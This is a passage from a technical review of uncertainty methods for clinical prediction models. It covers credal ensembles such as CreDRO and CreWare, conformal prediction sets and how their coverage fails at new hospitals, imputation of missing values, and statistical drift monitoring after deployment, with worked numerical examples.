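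Its main weakness is that the limits on $t$ are the same for every patient, so the width of an interval depends only on the predicted probability. If $t$ can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, a prediction of 50% becomes 38–62%, and a prediction of 95% becomes 92–97%. A network that is confidently wrong about slides from a new scanner would still get a narrow interval. The result is the same as allowing the odds to change by a factor $\Gamma$ of up to 1.65 in either direction, except that here the factor comes from the fit to the old data, not from a comparison between hospitals.

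More training data can also shrink the intervals to almost nothing. If a calibrated model predicted 20% for each of 1,000 training patients, then with $\alpha=0.95$ the limits on $t$ are about ±0.025, and the interval for such a patient is 19.6% to 20.4%.

### Training on the hardest cases

Wang and colleagues designed CreDRO to include disagreement about possible shifts. Each network in the ensemble learns from a different share of the training cases, always the ones it currently finds hardest. For network $i$ of $M$, the share is

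$$\delta_i=\delta_G+\frac{i-1}{M-1}(1-\delta_G),$$

where $\delta_G$ is the smallest share, usually one half. Training proceeds in batches of 128 cases. With five networks, the first learns from the 64 cases in each batch with the largest errors, the next three from 80, 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. Each network therefore minimises roughly the conditional value at risk, the average of its worst errors, at a different level. The lowest and highest predictions then form a box, as in the credal wrapper. Sorting the cases adds about 5% to the training time.

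The reasoning is that hard cases often come from small groups of patients, who may be more common at the next hospital, so concentrating on these cases prepares the network for that hospital. But CreDRO, like the reweighting bound, can't add cases that are missing from the original data, such as slides from a new scanner.

Hard cases may also have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by changing 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. CreDRO still did better than a version that emphasised cases at random, but its score for house numbers fell from 96.6% with correct labels to 92.2% and 88.9%. Mistakes in medical records are rarely random. If a hospital regularly codes one disease as another, those cases could look like a real minority group, and one of the networks might concentrate on learning the mistake.

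In their main comparison, with 20 networks, both the training and the credal set seemed to help. The figures are again the share of pairs in which a house number had the higher uncertainty:

| | Ordinary ensemble measure | Credal set and entropy difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Training on hard cases | 95.7% | 97.4% |

Two results cast doubt on whether preparing for shifts explains the gain. Raising $\delta_G$ from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the scores, even though at 0.9 no network ignores more than about a tenth of the cases. The advantage over the credal wrapper also nearly disappeared when other researchers repeated the comparison. With ten networks, Wang and colleagues report 97.0% for CreDRO and 94.6% for the wrapper, while *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* reports 97.2% and 97.1%.

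In a broader benchmark, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the task was to set aside likely errors, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and probability distributions over predictions, so the paper concludes that how the ensemble was built mattered more than how its uncertainty was represented. Several methods, including relative-likelihood ensembles and ordinary ensembles, were clearly better than one network at recognising unfamiliar images.

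### CreDRO on tissue from unseen centres

The most relevant evidence for medicine comes from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Wang and colleagues used a version of 50 slides from five medical centres in the Netherlands, with tumour areas marked. They cut the slides into small square tiles, and the task was to decide whether each tile contained tumour.

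| | Centres | Scanners | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 1 and 3 | 3DHistech | 383,406 |
| Validation | 0, 1 and 3 | 3DHistech | 110,561 |
| Test | 2 and 4 | Philips and Hamamatsu | 255,968 |

The training data therefore included no slides from either test centre or from either type of scanner used there. Wang and colleagues compared three ensembles of five networks each: CreDRO, an ordinary ensemble, and credal deep ensembles, an older method in which every network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. For the two credal methods, they measured uncertainty by the width of the interval. They then removed the most uncertain tiles step by step and calculated the accuracy on the rest, which should rise if the uncertainty is useful.

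CreDRO had the best results of the three over the whole range of removal rates. This comparison favors ensembles that start out more accurate, so the researchers also measured each improvement as a share of the largest one possible, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts as half. CreDRO did well on this measure too, and its intervals were noticeably wider for tiles it got wrong than for tiles it got right.

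The older credal ensemble's accuracy fell as the tiles with the widest intervals were removed. This happens when those tiles have a lower error rate than the rest. Suppose an ensemble classifies 900 of 1,000 tiles correctly, and the 100 with the widest intervals include only five of its 100 errors. Removing them leaves 805 correct tiles out of 900, so accuracy drops from 90% to 89.4%. A pathologist who checked only those 100 tiles would find five errors, but would have found about ten by checking 100 tiles at random.

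The likely cause is that the older method's intervals are too narrow to be informative. Löhr and colleagues explain that its training makes the lower and upper probabilities almost equal. On CIFAR-10, its intervals averaged 0.09 percentage points wide, compared with 1.8 for CreDRO. Even when a method outputs lower and upper probabilities, the gap between them may be uninformative, so a hospital should check this on its own cases before relying on it.

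The Camelyon17 test is smaller than its number of tiles suggests. Its 50 slides supplied about 15,000 tiles each on average, and tiles from one slide share the same patient, staining and scanner. For judging how CreDRO performs at new hospitals, the sample size is two. The centre and the scanner also changed together, so the results can't show which caused the errors. The comparison on these slides did not include the credal wrapper, so it is unclear how much of the gain over the ordinary ensemble came from training on hard cases.

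### Looking for similar training examples

CreWare, from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, takes a more direct approach to unfamiliar patients. It asks how many training examples resemble the new one:

1. A trained network turns every training image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the software stores these lists with the correct classes.
2. The network does the same for the new image. The software finds the 200 most similar training images and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower the less similar the image is.
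3. The software adds up the weights for each class. If $e_k$ is the total for class $k$ and $e$ is the total for all classes, the estimated probability is $\hat p_k=e_k/e$.
4. It treats these totals like patient counts and keeps every probability $p$ for class $k$ whose relative likelihood is high enough:

$$\left(\frac{p}{\hat p_k}\right)^{e_k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p_k}\right)^{e-e_k}\ge\alpha.$$

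The total $e$ determines the width of the interval. Suppose 80% of the weight belongs to one type of blood cell, and $\alpha$ is 0.95, the value in most of the experiments:

| Total weight of similar training images | Interval for that type |
|---|---|
| 40 | 78–82% |
| 0.5 | 59–94% |
| 0.05 | 15–100% |

An ensemble might give all three images the same narrow interval, because its networks can make similar predictions for an image unlike any in the training data.

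CreWare was also about ten times faster to train than ensembles of ten networks, because it needs only one trained network and one pass through the training images. The stored examples must be kept with the model, but replacing 45,000 of them with 1,000 typical ones hardly changed the results on CIFAR-10.

One experiment tested whether CreWare's sets widen when predictions get worse. It used a ResNet18 trained on BloodMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of blood cells, and applied 11 kinds of artificial damage to the test images, such as blur and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, accuracy fell considerably and the average width of CreWare's intervals grew substantially. The sets from the credal wrapper, credal Bayesian deep learning, relative-likelihood ensembles, decalibration and CreDRO barely grew, so a doctor who looked only at their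 width would have had little sign that accuracy had fallen. The results on damaged CIFAR-10 images were similar.

The contrast was even sharper for images that did not show blood cells. The table shows how often such an image had a higher entropy difference than an image of a real blood cell (guessing would give 50%).

| Unfamiliar images | Credal wrapper | CreDRO | Decalibration | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
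| Bowel tissue | 77.3% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| Skin lesions | 63.7% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 96.2% |
| Photographs of the retina | 6.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 99.5% |
| Breast ultrasound | 2.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 98.3% |

By this measure, the credal wrapper was more certain about a breast ultrasound than about a blood cell in 97.5% of pairs. The networks may have agreed on a confident answer, as in the example with the purple slides. But the result may also be partly due to the measure, because the entropy difference is also small when all the predictions are close to even odds. We can't tell these explanations apart from the scores alone.

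CreWare can't detect a change that the network has learned to ignore, because it measures similarity using the numbers that the network produces. The CreWare paper acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of those numbers and leaves this for further study. CreWare can't detect concept shift either, because it will still find plenty of similar training examples and give a narrow interval around the old risk.

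### What artificial damage does not show

The BloodMNIST experiment blurs images of blood cells, which changes neither the correct answers nor the mix of cell types. It therefore covers only one of the differences between hospitals, the appearance of the images. It can't show how the credal sets respond when a disease becomes more common, when patients arrive at an earlier stage, or when doctors define the diagnosis differently.

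Real differences in appearance may also be harder to detect than artificial ones. A new scanner or stain changes colour, sharpness and contrast together, often slightly, and may affect tumour and healthy tissue differently. The software that damages the images applies a known effect at one of five strengths, and nobody knows which of these, if any, matches the difference between two laboratories.

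CreWare's intervals could also be wide when the network's predictions are still correct, for example if a harmless change in colour made every image from a new hospital look unfamiliar. Doctors would soon learn to ignore them. The BloodMNIST test doesn't show how often this would happen, because accuracy fell as the damage grew. To find out, researchers would need images with confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals, including some where the network still works well.

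## Using conformal prediction sets and knowing when they fail

None of the credal sets from neural networks is guaranteed to contain the true risk at a known rate. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about the diagnosis instead. It turns any model's output into a list of diagnoses that contains the correct one for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but only if new patients resemble those used to calibrate the method.

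### From past errors to a list of diagnoses

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. The developer trains a model on one group of patients and then leaves it unchanged.
2. The developer chooses a score for how badly a diagnosis fits the model's prediction. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the diagnosis.
3. For each of $n$ held-out patients, called calibration patients, the software calculates the score of the correct diagnosis.
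4. It sorts these scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The list then contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%:

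| Heart failure | Pneumonia | Embolism | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Heart failure |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Heart failure, pneumonia |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | All three |

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares a conformal prediction set to a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor rules out the unlikely conditions and keeps the rest.

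The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 99 calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list contains the correct diagnosis if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. A bad model makes the lists longer but does not change this probability.

The 90% is also an average over all the groups of calibration patients that could have been chosen. For any one group of 99, the long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and for a group of 999, between 88% and 92%. With fewer than nine calibration patients, the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list of scores, so the software has to include every diagnosis.

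### An average over patients

Coverage can be much lower than 90% in some groups of patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, the average is still above 90%.

They found the same problem with diagnoses in a collection of skin images showing seven conditions. Coverage was on target overall, but it was too high for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and too low for each of the other six, including melanoma. Calibrating each condition separately would fix this, but rare conditions may not have enough confirmed cases to calibrate on.

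The guarantee doesn't cover lists of a particular length either. Suppose a test has only two possible answers, ill and healthy. Either of these outcomes gives 90% coverage:

| | One answer, correct | Both answers | One answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 0% | 90% | 10% |

When they give only one answer, model A is right 89% of the time and model B is always wrong. Real models are rarely as bad as model B, but a hospital that acts only on single answers can't use the conformal guarantee to judge how accurate those answers are. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most lists contained both kinds, so they were little help in deciding on treatment.

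### Putting a guarantee on a credal set

A conformal prediction set such as {heart failure, pneumonia} has a coverage rate but doesn't give the probability of each diagnosis. A credal set gives ranges for those probabilities, without a coverage rate. A conformal set with two diagnoses may mean that doctors know both risks well and the risks are nearly equal, or that the training data included few such patients.

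*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) combines conformal prediction with credal sets by treating a distribution as the correct answer. Each calibration patient needs a label such as "50% heart failure, 30% pneumonia, 20% embolism". The score is the distance between that label and the model's prediction, and the credal set for a new patient contains every distribution within the cut-off distance of the prediction. If the cut-off is a total variation distance of 0.15, a prediction of 50% heart failure becomes a range of 35–65%. The credal set is the same ball used in the methods for distribution shift, but its radius comes from past errors instead of judgement.

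The radius is the same for every patient, so an unusual patient doesn't get a larger set. A second version produces sets that can vary in size. It trains the model to predict a Dirichlet distribution over the possible labels and keeps the labels with a high enough relative likelihood.

Labels of this kind are rare in medicine because a record normally contains one diagnosis, but they can come from several experts who judge the same case. Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Coverage met or exceeded the target on average. In simulations, they replaced each true distribution with the frequencies in 1, 5, 10 or 100 random draws from it. The sets still contained the true distribution often enough in almost all cases, even with a single draw, but fewer draws produced larger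 sets. A formal guarantee for the true distribution requires a limit on the error in the labels, and how to choose that limit is an open problem.

Expert votes also measure opinion, which can differ from whether the patient has the disease. If 30 of 100 radiologists see a clot in a scan, the share of patients with such scans who have a clot may not be 30%. If all 100 make the same mistake, the label is wrong, and a prediction set with perfect coverage of such labels will contain that wrong label.

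In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) add a step that turns the credal set back into a list of diagnoses. They choose the shortest list whose lower probability is at least $1-\delta$, which means every distribution in the credal set gives the list at least that probability. If the credal set contains the true distribution with probability $1-\alpha$, the list contains the correct diagnosis with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, or about 90% when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. This coverage held in their tests, which included 1,947 skin cases that experts had rated as low, medium or high risk. They split the cases at random between calibration and testing, so the tests did not include a new clinic or a new group of experts.

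### CREDO for continuous outcomes

For an outcome such as days in hospital, the prediction is an interval instead of a list. The usual conformal method fits a lower and an upper limit to the training data, then moves both outwards until the intervals contain enough of the calibration outcomes. These intervals can be too narrow for unusual patients, because neither step depends on how many similar patients the training data include.

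Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, start from a credal set to avoid this:

1. A Bayesian model supplies many plausible versions of itself, and each version gives its own 90% interval for the patient.
2. The software discards the most extreme lower and upper limits and takes the outermost of those that remain. In an adaptive version, it discards fewer when the patient has few close neighbours in the training data, which makes the interval wider.
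3. For each calibration patient, it measures how far the actual outcome lies outside this interval, counting outcomes inside it as negative distances.
4. It takes the conformal cut-off of these distances and moves both limits outwards by that amount (or inwards, if the cut-off is negative).

Suppose the versions' own intervals average six days wide, the combined interval runs from 4 to 12 days, and the cut-off is half a day. The final interval is then 3.5 to 12.5 days, or nine days wide. Six of those days reflect aleatoric uncertainty, two reflect disagreement between the versions, and one comes from calibration. A doctor could see from this that more data about similar patients would not shorten the interval much.

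CREDO's average coverage reached the 90% target on all 12 public data sets used to test it, most of them on non-medical subjects such as the strength of concrete and the quality of wine. Its advantage was clearest on the concrete data, where the usual method's intervals were 17% narrower for unusual cases than for typical ones, while adaptive CREDO's were 15% wider. On one data set about electricity, however, CREDO's intervals were slightly narrower for unusual cases. The coverage guarantee still holds only on average and still requires exchangeability.

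### The credal set behind every conformal list

Ordinary conformal prediction can also be described as a credal method, even when each label is a single diagnosis. Each possible diagnosis has a p-value, which is the share of the 100 scores (the 99 calibration scores and its own) that are at least as high as its own. As Caprio and colleagues explain, Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin raise the largest p-value to 1 and use the results as upper probabilities. For example, p-values of 0.80 for heart failure, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.04 for embolism become upper probabilities of 1, 0.30 and 0.04. The upper probability of a group of diagnoses is the largest value in the group.

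The lower probability of heart failure is then 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the lower probability of the pair {heart failure, pneumonia} is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The pair is the shortest list with a lower probability of at least 90%. It is also the conformal list, which keeps every diagnosis with a p-value above 0.10. According to Cabezas and colleagues, later work proved that the two lists are always the same.

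This link lets researchers apply credal measures of uncertainty to conformal predictions, but it adds no information about the patient. The 4% for embolism is the score's rank among past patients, so it doesn't show that this patient's risk is below 4%. If the patient comes from a different population, the credal set is as unreliable as the list.

### Coverage at other hospitals

An extreme failure appears in a study of chronic kidney disease by Eniolade (2026), *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. The home data were 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India. Eniolade trained five models on 279 of them, used 60 for calibration and tested on the other 61. He then applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, with a target of 90% throughout:

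| Model | Coverage at home | Coverage in Boston | Boston patients given one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 96.7% | 22.7% | 47.4% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 93.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 99.0% |

The lists did not get longer in Boston to account for the models' errors. Logistic regression gave every patient a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The remaining patients in the last column got an empty list, which happens when neither answer fits well enough. Gradient boosting gave an empty list to more than half of the Boston patients but only 3% of patients at the home site, a difference that would at least have been a warning.

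Eniolade names three causes. The disease was less common in Boston (23.7% of patients, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data). Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so he filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The Indian data were also too easy, since all five models separated ill from healthy patients perfectly in the Indian test but did little better than chance in Boston.

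The change in prevalence alone can't explain the collapse in coverage. If coverage at home was 96.7% and 62.5% of patients were ill, coverage among the healthy must have been at least 91%. If the signs of disease had been the same in both places, coverage in Boston would then have been at least 93%. Most of the drop must have come from changes in the inputs or in the meaning of the diagnosis. In Boston, Eniolade derived the diagnosis from a blood measure of kidney function. Logistic regression's coverage of 23.7% equals the share of Boston patients with the disease, so listing only "kidney disease" for everyone would have produced the same coverage.

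Eniolade calls this a stress test, not an external validation. The Boston records are a small sample published for software practice, and only 23 of the patients had the disease. The study shows how far coverage can fall when a model receives the wrong kind of data, but it doesn't estimate the fall at a typical second hospital.

Mehrtens and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the Camelyon17 lymph node slides. They trained five networks on images from three centres and calibrated them on 1,000 images at a time. Coverage met the target on other images from those centres but fell below it at the two remaining centres. It also fell below the target when they changed the proportion of tumour images from the original centres, without altering any image.

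The second result follows because coverage is an average. Suppose a method covers 95% of healthy tissue and 70% of tumours. Its overall coverage is 90% if a fifth of the images show tumours, but 80% if three fifths do.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models on business records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. All eight tasks concerned supply chains, such as predicting a customer's payment terms or the shipping conditions of an order, so the study is not medical evidence, even though its title mentions COVID-19. Coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points, although all eight tasks went through the same upheaval. The falls tended to be larger for models that relied heavily on a single input. It would be worth checking whether this is also true of medical models, which the study did not test.

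### Repairs and what they assume

If the new hospital has the same kinds of patients in different proportions, the software can weight the calibration patients to match. Suppose it has 99 routine and 99 severe cases for calibration:

| Cut-off | Routine cases at or below it | Severe cases at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 88 |

At the home hospital, a quarter of patients are severe cases, and a cut-off of 0.6 gives coverage of 0.75 × 95/100 + 0.25 × 75/100 = 90%. If 80% of patients at the new hospital are severe cases, the same cut-off gives only 79% coverage, and the new hospital needs a cut-off of 0.8 to reach 90%. Its lists would then include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%, instead of 40%.

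Wang and colleagues handle unknown proportions by training a second model to estimate which group each new patient belongs to, so their guarantee depends on how accurate its estimates are. For covariate shift in general, a calibration patient's weight is how common their record is at the new hospital divided by how common it is at the old one. Estimating this weight requires records from the new hospital but not outcomes. For prevalence shift, the weights are the same prevalence ratios that Godau and colleagues used to recalibrate their networks. None of these weights helps if the risk for the same record has changed, or if the new hospital has patients unlike any in the calibration data.

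When the hospital can't estimate the weights, it can choose a cut-off that works for every distribution in a credal set. If the share of severe cases could be anything up to 80%, the cut-off of 0.8 is sufficient for the whole range. The other sets used for distribution shift also lead to simple rules, here for 99 calibration patients and a 90% target:

| How the new patients may differ | Cut-off |
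|---|---|
| Not at all | 90th smallest score |
| No kind of patient is more than 1/0.9 times as common as before | 91st |
| 5% of patients may be of any kind | 95th |
| 10% of patients may be of any kind | None, so every diagnosis is listed |

In the third row, the method may miss all the patients of unknown kinds, so it must cover 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the others to reach 90% overall. In the last row, it would have to cover all the others, which no cut-off based on 99 patients can guarantee. A credal set that seems modest can therefore make the lists useless when the target is high.

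Adaptive updating does not require a description of the shift in advance. Each time an outcome arrives, the software makes later lists slightly longer if the patient's list missed the correct diagnosis and slightly shorter if it included it. For a 90% target, the change after a miss is nine times as large as the change after a success, so the two balance when the lists miss the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten. This controls average coverage over a long period, but coverage may be poor for early patients. The method also needs outcomes to arrive quickly, so it cannot correct quickly for an event such as readmission within 30 days. In the supply-chain tasks, Lee found that adaptive updating restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative.

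The most dependable repair is to recalibrate on local patients with confirmed diagnoses. This assumes only that later patients will resemble the new calibration patients, however the hospitals differ. In the Camelyon17 test, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new centres restored the target coverage. Those images probably came from the same few slides as the test images, so 1,000 may be too few for slides from new patients. Local calibration also can't make the model better at distinguishing diagnoses. In Boston, where the kidney models did little better than chance, a cut-off with 90% coverage would have given many patients sets containing both answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a hospital with enough confirmed cases might do better to use them to improve the model.

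### Why some patterns of missing values have low coverage

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that average coverage holds after almost any imputation, whatever the reason the values are missing. Calibration patients and new patients remain exchangeable if the software imputes their missing values in the same way. Poor imputations raise the scores of both groups, and the cut-off rises to compensate.

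But a patient without an important test needs a wider interval than a patient with a complete record. Suppose an outcome depends on a blood test with a coefficient of 2, the test result has a standard deviation of 1 given the other inputs, and the remaining noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The correct 90% intervals are

$$2\times1.645\times\sqrt{1}=3.3\quad\text{with the test},\qquad 2\times1.645\times\sqrt{2^2\times1+1}=7.4\quad\text{without it}.$$

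An interval 3.3 wide would cover only about 54% of patients without the test. If few patients lack it, the overall average hardly changes.

Missing data augmentation, proposed by Zaffran and colleagues, makes the calibration patients resemble the new one. If the new patient has no lactate result, the software deletes the calibration patients' lactate results, fills in the gaps and calculates the cut-off from the scores. The exact version uses only calibration patients who have every value that the new patient has, so it may have too few. The nested version keeps all calibration patients. When one of them lacks further values, the software temporarily hides those values in the new patient's record too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

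The guarantee for each pattern requires that values go missing completely at random, meaning that whether a value is missing is unrelated to any of the patient's values. This assumption is stricter than MAR and often false in emergency care, as the Bordeaux oxygen readings showed. The nested version also requires that the outcome never becomes more predictable when more values are missing.

Even so, the method did well when used to predict platelet levels on arrival at hospital for 28,855 French trauma patients. There were seven inputs, with 7% of values missing. Ordinary conformal prediction exceeded 90% coverage on average but fell short for patients with complete records. Augmentation raised their coverage above 90% and produced shorter intervals on average. The results exclude the rarest combinations of missing tests, those found in 200 patients or fewer.

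Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, remove the assumption about why values are missing:

1. The software fills the gaps in the calibration records with random draws from a model of the missing values, which may use the patients' outcomes.
2. It deletes the values that the new patient lacks.
3. It estimates how much more common each resulting record and outcome is among real patients with this pattern than among the altered calibration patients. This ratio becomes the weight $\omega_i$ of calibration patient $i$.
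4. It takes the cut-off from the weighted scores, or keeps calibration patients at random with a probability proportional to their weights and uses the ordinary cut-off.

With the correct weights, coverage reaches the target for every missingness pattern, even if the values are missing not at random (MNAR). In practice the weights are estimated, and coverage can fall below the target by up to the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. The estimates are likely to be worst for rare patterns, because there are few real patients to estimate the weights from.

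In simulations with ten inputs, ordinary conformal prediction after imputation covered 90.6% of cases overall but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing values. The new intervals met the target for each pattern and were about 30% narrower than those from nested augmentation. Leaving out the weights lowered the worst coverage only to about 89%. With 100 inputs, the weighted version fell slightly short of the target, at about 88%, while the version that keeps patients at random reached 91%. On measurements of concrete, the new intervals were 10% to 12% narrower than those from nested augmentation. The method has not yet had a clinical test like the one on the trauma records.

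*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (Kong, Liu and Yang, 2025) suggests a simpler weighting that gives more influence to calibration patients with gaps in their data similar to the new patient's. The weights come from a similarity measure, so there is no ratio to estimate, but the guarantee weakens to the extent that the calibration patients still differ from the new patient.

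All these methods use calibration patients from the same source as the new patient. Augmentation can still help with missing results at a hospital that never runs some of the tests. In the kidney study, Eniolade could have deleted the seven inputs missing in Boston from the Indian calibration records before setting the cut-off. The lists would then have reflected how well the models work without those inputs, but would not have accounted for any other difference between the two hospitals.

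## Monitoring for drift after deployment

A credal set or conformal cut-off that suits a hospital one year may not suit it the next. Drift detection uses statistical checks to find changes in a deployed model's inputs, outputs or errors. The main difficulty is that the data available soonest are the least useful for judging whether the predictions are wrong.

### What staff can watch, and when

| What staff can track | When they know it | What a change may mean |
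|---|---|---|
| Test results, ages and other inputs | At once | Different patients, a new test kit or a fault in the data feed |
| Missing values and the age of each result | At once | Staff order tests differently |
| Predicted risks and number of alerts | At once | Inputs that matter to the model have changed |
| Width of risk ranges and length of lists | At once | More patients are unlike those in the training data |
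| Errors, calibration and coverage | After the outcome | Predictions have become worse |

The width of the ranges is a useful signal only if the method gives wider ranges to unfamiliar patients, and most of the neural-network methods barely did. A jump in the share of empty lists, as in the kidney disease study, can also alert staff to drift before any outcome is known.

The age of a test result can affect a prediction as much as its value. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction that a warning system called BEACON made for 212 intensive-care patients in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for an improvement in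 the patient. The effect had appeared minor in an earlier test on past records, but that test left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing.

### Testing whether inputs have changed

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating such comparisons as two-sample tests. The null hypothesis is that earlier and recent patients come from the same distribution. For a single measurement, one option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of earlier patients whose value is at most $x$, and $F_1(x)$ the same share among recent patients. The test uses the largest gap between them:

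$$D=\max_x|F_0(x)-F_1(x)|.$$

With $n$ patients in each group, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. That threshold is 6.1 percentage points for 1,000 patients but only 0.6 for 100,000, so a large hospital will get alarms about changes too small to matter. For missing values, comparing two proportions is enough. If lactate is missing for 300 of 1,000 earlier patients and 360 of 1,000 recent ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 230 comparisons.

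Testing each of a model's 48 inputs at the 5% level would produce 2.4 false alarms per round on average. Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs combine, such as when fever and low oxygen begin to occur in the same patients but each remains as common as before. A classifier trained to tell recent patients from earlier ones can reveal this change, but Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on many variables at once need more patients.

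### Monitoring errors without too many false alarms

Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran an independent test at the 5% significance level every month would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that ADWIN, an established drift detector, limits the chance of a false alarm within one window of data but not over the whole stream. It proposes a calibration monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

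Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the same kind of guarantee for any bounded measure of error:

1. The hospital chooses a measure of error and the largest increase $\varepsilon$ that it will tolerate.
2. The software uses patients with known outcomes to calculate an upper confidence limit $U$ for the original error.
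3. As new outcomes arrive, it updates a lower confidence limit $L_t$ for the average error since deployment. The method makes this limit valid at all times at once.
4. It raises an alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If the average error never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$. For example, if $U$ is 12.5% and the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower limit passes 17.5%. Outcomes may arrive late, which delays the alarm.

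The same procedure can track the coverage of prediction sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of artificial fog to photographs and tolerated a five-point drop in coverage. Only the heaviest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than that. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm at all three levels.

An error rate averaged since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its first 2,000 patients and 30% of the next 1,000. The overall error rate is still only 16.7%, too low to raise an alarm in the example. Starting a new test with every patient solves this but weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ patients before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 patients, $\delta$ has to be 0.0001, and such a strict test needs more evidence to detect a real change.

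*KAISEN* (2026) studied this trade-off by adding artificial drift to data for clinical risk models and comparing three alarm thresholds. In one group of patients, the highest threshold produced no false alarms but delayed the true ones, so a degraded model scored patients for longer. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to weigh the clinical harm of delay against the work of reviewing false alarms.

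### Betting against a credal set

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, test whether outcomes still fit a set of distributions. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on each new outcome. If the outcome is $y$, the bet multiplies the capital by $e(y)$. A bet is fair if no distribution in the credal set $Q$ makes it profitable on average, which means its upper expectation is at most one:

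$$\overline{E}(e)=\max_{p\in Q}\sum_y p(y)e(y)\le 1.$$

The software raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. If every patient's true distribution is in the set, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most $\alpha$, even if the distribution changes from patient to patient.

For the embolism range of 15% to 28%, a bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 if a patient has an embolism and by 0.8 otherwise is fair, because its highest expected multiplier is 0.28 × 1.5 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.996, which is below 1. If 23 of the next 50 patients have an embolism, the capital grows to $1.5^{23}\times0.8^{27}$, or about 27 times its starting value. This exceeds the threshold of 20 for $\alpha=0.05$, so the hospital should stop relying on the range. This bet detects only risks above the range, but the gambler can put half of the starting capital on an opposite bet to detect risks below it.

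This monitor isn't designed to detect a rise in risk from 15% to 28%, because both values are in the set. If the set is very wide, almost no data can contradict it. A long period without drift also slows detection. After 50 patients with ten embolisms, the capital is only 0.008, so it would take much longer to reach 20 after a later rise in risk. Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors in 23 environments, none of them medical.

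### D3M: disagreement on patients without outcomes

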